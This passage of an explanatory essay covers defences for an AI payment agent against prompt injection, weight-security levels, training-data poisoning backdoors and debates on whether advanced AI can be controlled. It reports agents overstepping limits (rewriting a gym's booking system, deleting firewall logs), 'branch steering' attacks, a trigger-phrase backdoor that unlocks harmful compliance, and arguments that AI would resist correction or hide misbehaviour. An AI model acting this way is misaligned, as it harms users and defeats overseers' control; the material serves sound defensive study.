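The interpreter enforces the plan and the rules about data, but the company still depends on the privileged model to write a sensible plan and on the quarantined model to read the invoice correctly.

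### Approval, logs and shutdown

Some payments should wait for a person to approve them. The bank can hold any transfer above $1,000 until a member of staff confirms it with a login that the agent doesn't have. The model can't skip this step, but how much the step helps depends on how carefully the person checks. Willison worries about "user fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. He notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. The company should therefore require approval only for steps that are costly or hard to undo. The approval screen should also show the bank's own record of the payee and amount rather than the model's summary, which a hostile email could have influenced.

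Approval is useful even when there is no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user asked only for a booking at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. An approval step would have helped only if a developer had thought to require one for changes to other people's bookings.

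The company also needs records that the agent can't alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The bank and the file server should therefore keep their own logs, which the agent has no permission to change. Somebody also has to monitor these logs. David C recommends looking for failed requests, because attackers usually need several tries. A series of refused payments to unregistered accounts, for example, would be a good reason to investigate.

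To shut the agent down, staff cancel its keys at the bank, the mail server and the file store. This works whatever the model does, and the clerk can keep working because the agent has its own identity. The company should rehearse the procedure, partly to find out what happens to payments already in the queue. A shutdown can't recover money that has already left the account, but the daily limit caps the loss, which no filter can do. At $5,000 a day, the agent can send at most $10,000 if staff take two days to notice a problem.

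### How well CaMeL works, and how many tasks it prevents

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel systems. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

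Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each configuration. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
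| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are also uncertain, since no successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.996^100) of succeeding at least once. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because the design explains why this kind of attack should fail, while GPT-5.5's zero has no such explanation.

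The same researchers measured the effect on performance using 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points, or 15 tasks. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can only follow the branches its planner anticipated, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

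Those tests did not use rules about where data may flow, and such rules can block more tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues did use them when they ran the original AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks (51%), 42 of which CaMeLoT also completed. They did not run the model without a defence, and 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plan was poor, so not every failure can be attributed to CaMeL. But both systems blocked the same 17 tasks even though there were no attacks. Six of these were among the 16 banking tasks, which most resemble the payment agent's work.

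The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for events such as a cookie notice appearing. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

### Attacks that remain

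An attacker can still deceive an agent whose planner is separated from untrusted text. The clerk's request might produce a plan that pays Harlow Print if the goods have arrived and waits if they haven't. An email with a fake delivery note could then make the agent pay too early by triggering a legitimate branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their examples, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, so the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website.

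Rules about data are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to check the first. They also devised attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each method, and they expect any defence of this kind to be probabilistic. As with other imperfect filters, even a low failure rate would then let some attacks through over many attempts.

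CaMeL also relies on the person making the request and the model writing the plan being trustworthy. A dishonest clerk could ask for a fraudulent payment directly, and a planning model with the wrong aims could write a harmful program without seeing a hostile email. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading would not restrict either of them, but the register, the payment limit and the approval step still would. The interpreter can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs inherits a weakness from CaMeL's, which sometimes fails to detect that a value depends on untrusted data.

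### What design can guarantee

Good design can give the company a few firm guarantees. If the bank's software works correctly, the agent can't pay an account outside the register or spend more than $5,000 in a day, whatever emails it receives and however badly the model behaves. But design can't guarantee that the agent pays only genuine invoices, because that depends on facts the software can't check.

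The agencies behind the Australian guidance conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the payment agent should probably prepare payments and leave a person to send them. This gives up some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper on secure agent designs that states this trade-off openly. Its designs "explicitly prevent" agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Better planning models should reduce the inconvenience for routine work such as paying a known supplier, but they will help much less with a request like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because nobody can plan the response to an email before reading it.

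## Protecting frontier models as national-security assets

The limits on the payment agent hold because its owners control the computers around it. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any such limits or the developer's filters. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but the thief can remove much of it with some further training.

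A thief who steals a model avoids most of the cost of developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief still needs chips, but far fewer than the developer used for training.

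A developer can't cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, Astra, that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole its weights could use that ability against targets of their choice.

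Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of US national-security policy proposals, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier, so a Chinese developer who copied the best American model would gain less than a year. But that is plenty of time to use a model like Astra for attacks.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing employees, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions and storming the building. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class and suggested measures that might achieve it. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

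| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
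| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Suppose they fill 2 terabytes, and a device lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold them. Copying the weights would take 200 days, yet 10 gigabytes is enough for more than a billion words of text. The limit works even if the thief controls all the software on those machines. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be incredibly useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. A limit like this probably suits a research cluster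 better than a public service with a huge number of users.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many of the national-security experts said that most such operations they knew of had never become public, so public evidence can't settle the disagreement, and the upper levels are educated guesses.

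### How long the highest level would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work might take years, without saying how many. A year later, RAND researcher Sella Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would still be years away from protecting AI against hostile states, and proposed a government programme lasting two or three years.

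The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first draft came out in March, concentrates on the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips, because nobody can retrofit these on short notice.

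The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. It puts the model weights in enclaves inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only approved and digitally signed code may run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data. People who enter the most sensitive areas without an escort need the highest of five levels of vetting and must work in pairs.

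Some of this requires products that companies can't yet buy. The chips should decrypt the weights only internally and block access by the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't built to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private vetting can keep out foreign agents, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a leading state.

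The schedule may be too slow. They expect SL5 to matter most for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If these forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 will be built before SL5 is ready.

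### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their protections in their own terms, without giving a RAND security level. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3. That would make them hard targets for criminals and insiders, but not for leading states.

Anthropic's own claim is broadly consistent with this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections the company introduced that year, partly to keep people from stealing model weights. In its roadmap, Anthropic describes the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

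An incident in April showed the difference between using a model and having its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, on the day its limited release began. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes improper use of the same model by contractors, reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could cut off these users because it still controlled the computers the model was on.

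OpenAI tightened its controls in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It strengthened the encryption and protection of model weights and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic has reported more about how it might reach something like SL5. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given physical security the same attention. It aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027, and has since delayed a training run partly to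 protect its weights better. This is faster progress than its doubts in May suggested, but a prototype without comparable physical security is still well short of SL5.

### Arnold's case for military-grade protection

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that AI companies cannot protect frontier models alone. He compares companies working towards superintelligence to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He thinks expecting an AI company to fight off a foreign intelligence service with its own security budget is as unreasonable as expecting the owner of a nuclear plant to do so.

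He relies heavily on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which called the laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and a technique for working out the design of a small AI model from the power its hardware consumes. The report dates from April 2025, so the laboratories may have fixed some of these weaknesses since then.

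Arnold does not want to treat all AI this way. His proposal has three tiers:

- Developers of low-risk models would only have to disclose a minimum of information.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish more and carry out safety evaluations, while keeping weights and important new methods secret.
- Developers of high-risk models would have to use secure data centres audited by the government. Their staff would need security clearances and continuing training, and the law would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

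A task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the thresholds, based on traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. Arnold also supported a bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook for advanced AI.

The case for government involvement is strongest at SL5. As with ordinary software, outsiders bear much of the loss from weak security. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, and that only governments have the legal powers SL5 requires.

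Even if a laboratory protected its weights very well, rivals could copy a model's abilities in other ways. Much of a laboratory's advantage lies in its methods, which its researchers know from memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. This is presumably why Arnold wants to classify methods as well as models. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

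### Cost, slower research and secrecy

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. IAPS also proposes a small pilot, partly because nobody yet knows what the more advanced measures would cost. Starting with a pilot seems right, since far less money would be lost if it failed.

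Strong security also slows research. At SL5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Under the task force's draft, people would have to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. A company that accepted all these delays alone would fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to impose the same rules on every frontier developer.

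Secrecy is a more serious problem, because outside scrutiny is one of the few ways to discover that a developer is being careless. Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, warns that officials could dismiss any critic for not knowing what the secret systems can do. They could also keep decisions about acceptable risk away from voters by calling those decisions matters of national security. Arnold has written extensively about the harm from excessive government secrecy, but still thinks secrecy is necessary for the most dangerous models.

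Outside evaluators with security clearances might be a partial solution. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access than outsiders normally get. Cleared evaluators could do the same work at a classified site. But if they found something alarming, they might be free to tell only the officials who had classified it.

### Leicht's warning about rivalry and sabotage

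Leicht objects more broadly to "securitisation", by which he means moving AI, and decisions about it, from civilians to the national-security establishment. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht points out that this proposal assumes AI will become a military matter. If governments treat a data centre as a strategic weapon, their rivals have a reason to attack it before the weapon is ready. He also expects military competition to make developers cut corners on safety.

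Leicht denies that securitisation is inevitable. When he wrote, American military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defence budget, and President Trump had presented OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project almost entirely in civilian terms. Phones, computers and the internet became strategically vital while remaining mostly commercial. Leicht suspects that people predict securitisation partly because it would benefit them. Established laboratories would gain protection from new competitors, defence firms would gain contracts, and safety advocates would gain a hearing from Republicans who dislike ordinary regulation. Other people then prepare for the change they keep hearing about, which helps bring it about. He thinks securitisation would be very hard to reverse.

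This objection is much weaker against the lower levels. A developer can encrypt its weights, restrict access and limit outgoing data without giving the Pentagon any say in what it builds. Leicht's concerns apply once protection requires state vetting, classified intelligence and government-owned sites, roughly at SL5. Better protection could also encourage sabotage, since a state that can no longer steal a rival's model may decide to destroy it instead. But weak protection gives rival countries little reason to develop their models carefully if they expect those models to be stolen.

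Leicht accepts that some external shock could make securitisation worthwhile, and calls support for it a reasonable position. Nevo and the task force both propose the sensible compromise of developing SL5 as an option without applying it to everything. But a government that has spent tens of billions on secure data centres will be tempted to use them.

### Poisoned data and models bought for defence

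Governments also need to protect themselves from flaws in the models they buy. Nevo reports that the value of AI-related US federal contracts rose by almost 1,200% in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. An enemy who can't steal a military model might try to corrupt it, perhaps starting by posting documents on the public web for the developer to collect as training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this would take. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion learned numbers. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger phrase. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training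 data, each containing some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. Under that assumption, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest, which had about 22 times as much data.

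The researchers found the same pattern when they further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1, on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor was more worrying because its trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

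This is good evidence that planting a simple backdoor takes little effort, but weaker evidence of a threat to military systems. An enemy would want something subtler and more harmful than gibberish, such as a model that overlooks one type of aircraft. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, or whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. A model with 13 billion learned numbers is also small by frontier standards.

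A buyer would still struggle to rule out a backdoor, because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring developers to isolate outside data until software and people have checked it, but they admit that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers.

Provenance records, which show where a model and its components came from, would help with a different kind of tampering. Nevo wants the US Department of Commerce to track AI hardware and software from manufacture to use. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model after testing. But the check would not detect a backdoor learned in training, because the weights would be the ones the developer intended to supply.

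Buyers and developers can also disagree about what a military model should be used for. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's misuse report includes state surveillance and weapons software among the activities the company shut down, in cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. A government that buys a model may want it for similar work, and may reasonably think that elected officials should decide this rather than a supplier. The supplier may answer that it shouldn't have to help with work it considers wrong. Security affects which side gets its way, because a developer can watch for forbidden uses on its own servers but not on a classified network it can't see. There it has to rely on the contract and on the model's trained refusals, which a government that holds the weights can remove with further training.

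### Dangers inside the vault

Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests this year, without anyone having stolen their weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside contractor's misconfigured environment let them reach the internet. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' capabilities. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company's staff still rely on it.

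Some defences against spies would also work against a misaligned model. A limit on outgoing data makes it hard for either a thief or the model itself to copy the model to another computer. But a model could sabotage the research inside an enclave without sending anything out. Thiergart and colleagues recognise this threat, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

These defences also cannot protect anyone from the model's owner. Requiring two people to work together near the weights can stop a rogue engineer, but not an order from the chief executive or from the government that owns the data centre.

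## The case that no engineering can make advanced AI safe

Every defence so far leaves some chance of failure. A company can accept that risk when the worst outcome is $10,000 sent to the wrong supplier. Some people argue that nobody should accept it from an AI system far more capable than its makers, because humanity might not survive the first serious failure. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, has argued this for years.

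### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, even though computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before they spend years looking for one. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He grants that easy cases have solutions, since anyone can check a tic-tac-toe program line by line, but he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it as technology advances.

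He gave the argument in its simplest form to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. It has four premises:

1. Permanent control of a superintelligence requires software that has no bugs and stays that way for a hundred years or more.
2. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs.
3. A system that rewrites its own code can escape any check that people made beforehand.
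4. After an existential failure, nobody is left to fix the bug.

He concludes that permanent control is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. He thinks people may do a good job with the next few models, but can't do it for ever.

Complex software has bugs. Even the small seL4 microkernel took years to prove correct, and engineers have no comparable proof for larger programs. Yampolskiy adds that mathematicians have found errors in proofs they had trusted for centuries. A program that checks proofs is also software, so somebody has to check it too.

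Yampolskiy's claim about self-modifying systems is too strong. A proof about one version of a program doesn't cover the next, and he points out that a system could also store part of its code outside the machine. But engineers could refuse to run any new version until they had a proof for it too. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but developers need only one capable program that they can verify, and they may design it to be verifiable. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky against people who declare safe AI impossible: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." Nobody knows how to build a capable model that can be verified this way, so Yampolskiy's claim may be true in practice for a long time.

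The weakest premise is that control requires software with no bugs. Most bugs are harmless, and Fridman objected that there is "a big leap" from unintended behaviour to the deaths of billions. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do. That explains why a superintelligence's worst failure would be terrible, but it doesn't show that every failure would be that bad. His argument that "attackers only need to find one exploit" is stronger, because a system trying to escape would look for a bug that let it do so. So a single flaw might well be fatal if the system is working against its makers, but this is much less likely if it isn't.

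Yampolskiy also argues that, even without bugs, nobody can have both complete control over an AI and complete safety. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the highway. One with some common sense pulls onto the shoulder, and one that models the passenger's wishes drives to a rest stop because he probably needs the toilet. The most independent car ignores the request and takes him to the gym because exercise would be good for him. Yampolskiy argues that people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and that they give up control if they let the machine decide instead. That seems right, but people often accept compromises between control and safety. He also concedes that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", so even a sound proof that people can't fully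 control AI would not show that it will kill them.

He also reproduces another writer's proof that the control problem has no global solution. In the proof, someone takes a safe AI program, removes its safety features and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This could happen, but only if the attacker obtains the program. A developer that keeps its model weights secret can prevent it, at least until someone independently builds an equally capable system.

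### Yudkowsky and Soares: developers can't choose a model's aims

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reach a similar forecast for different reasons. Their book argues that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their claim concerns present methods and the time available, and they don't claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky has said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. MIRI's *The Problem* also allows that safer designs exist in principle but calls them a long-term hope.

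MIRI begins by observing that a system has to pursue goals to finish long, difficult tasks. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, without needing feelings or desires. A system that could run a large engineering project would need the same persistence, and companies are trying to build such systems because they would be very useful.

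An AI that persistently pursues a goal, whatever the goal, has reason to treat people as obstacles, because it will probably fail if somebody switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. More money, computers and influence would also help it achieve almost any goal. MIRI therefore infers that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction and compete with people for resources.

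Developers could avoid this by giving the system the right goal, but MIRI thinks they don't know how. Many different goals could produce the good behaviour that training rewards. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue ("outer alignment") from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system ("inner alignment"). It regards the second as more basic because developers can't yet reliably give a system the goal they choose.

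Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, but they ended up wanting things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Soares told Clearer Thinking that these tastes led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented fast food. A small mismatch became a large one when technology changed, and he expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down similarly.

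Testing might not reveal the problem in time. MIRI compares testing to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. Some dangerous behavior would appear only once a system was strong enough to succeed at it, so developers would first face it when a mistake could be fatal. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

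The strength of this argument depends a lot on the analogy with evolution, which is imperfect. Natural selection could not inspect brains, invent test situations or retrain adults who had acquired the wrong tastes, whereas developers can do versions of all three with AI models. MIRI accepts that deep learning is "much less random" than natural selection, but says both find simple solutions that just about work and then build on them. Christiano observes that models increasingly cheat to get high scores, which is some evidence from real systems for the worry. He and MIRI both warn that training against visible misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it.

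A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last may matter most, because if weaker systems show the same faults in a milder form, developers can practise fixing them. MIRI expects many of the important faults to appear only later, which is possible but hard to test in advance.

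### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would have accidents even if everyone was competent and nobody meant harm. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he identified two properties that make this likely. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in.

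Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Each fault was fairly small. Perrow warned that adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one brings new interactions.

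Groups of AI agents seem to fit Perrow's description. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents could together leak private data even though each one ran a secure design, which is the kind of interaction he had in mind. Agents also act within seconds, so they may make several more mistakes before a person notices the first.

But by "normal" Perrow meant that accidents are built into such systems, though he thought they were rare. He wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their worst accidents would be intolerable, but to keep and improve other systems, such as chemical plants and air travel. His thesis therefore counts against building superintelligence only if its worst accidents would be intolerable too.

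Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued with three colleagues in 2009 that Perrow was too pessimistic because he confused safety with reliability. A system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. Backup copies of the same software would have done the same. Leveson wants engineers to identify the states a system must never enter and design controls to prevent them. Engineers can also remove unnecessary complexity and build in more time to respond, so Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are partly design choices.

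The daily limit on the payment agent is a control of this kind. It works because the unsafe state is easy to describe and the bank enforces the limit. Leveson's approach is a good answer to Perrow wherever engineers can describe the unsafe states and enforce the controls. With a superintelligence, engineers would struggle to list the unsafe states, and the system might be better at evading the controls than they were at designing them.

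### From "never perfect" to "inevitable"

Suppose that r_t is the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in year t, if none has happened before. The chance of surviving T years is then

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 years it is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The best version of Yampolskiy's remark that "there is always a bug" is that even a small risk becomes a near certainty if people keep taking it for long enough.

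The result changes if the risk keeps falling. The table compares several patterns, and the yearly risk never reaches zero in any of them.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 0% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% |
| 10% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 36% | 36% |
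| 1% in year 1, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 0%, but still 87% after a million years |

The chance of surviving forever stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and no single year's risk is 100%. So a system can be imperfectly safe every year without being certain to fail. In the last row, failure is eventually certain, but few people would change their plans because of it.

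The table also counts against Yampolskiy's statement that, for existential harm, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Cutting a constant risk from 1% to 0.1% a year provides only partial safety, but it raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%.

For extinction within a century to be 99.9% likely, the risk would have to average about 6.7% a year. Nothing in his premises about bugs implies a risk that high. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that even 99.9% reliability would not be enough for a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If errors were independent, the risk from each decision would have to be under about 3 in 10^21 to keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1%. But this calculation treats every decision as a separate opportunity to end the world, and hardly any of them would be.

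Yampolskiy has a better reason to expect high risk. He thinks developers can make models more capable just by spending more, but ten times the money does not produce ten times the safety, so the gap keeps growing. If so, r_t would rise. An annual risk that started at 0.1% and grew by a tenth each year would leave about a 30% chance of surviving 50 years. Amodei's view that the danger depends on builders' choices implies that careful people can lower r_t quickly. The fact that software always has bugs can't settle which of these forecasts is right.

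Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the danger to come at once, when somebody first builds a superintelligence, so their argument doesn't rely on risk accumulating over time. If the risk that year is 90% and later risk follows the third row of the table, the overall chance of survival is about 9% (0.1 × 0.9). Even if later improvements removed all the remaining risk, it would rise only to 10%.

### LeCun's turbojets

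Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that there will be any such moment. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts that developers will first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then smarter ones, adding guardrails and correcting them when they fail. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

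LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which runs at extreme temperatures for many hours but is reliable enough that people cross oceans on planes with only two. Engineers had no general theory of turbojet safety. They refined the design over decades, and they didn't need a separate safety group because a better engine is also a safer one. Like Yampolskiy, LeCun doesn't expect a mathematical proof that AI is safe, but he doesn't think one is needed.

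The engine analogy shows that people can make a complicated machine very safe without making it perfect. But an engine failure kills at most the people on board and those below, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next flight. An AI system may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which an engine cannot do. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was recoverable in the way LeCun expects, since people could still shut the agents down. The dispute is over whether failures will stay recoverable as systems improve.

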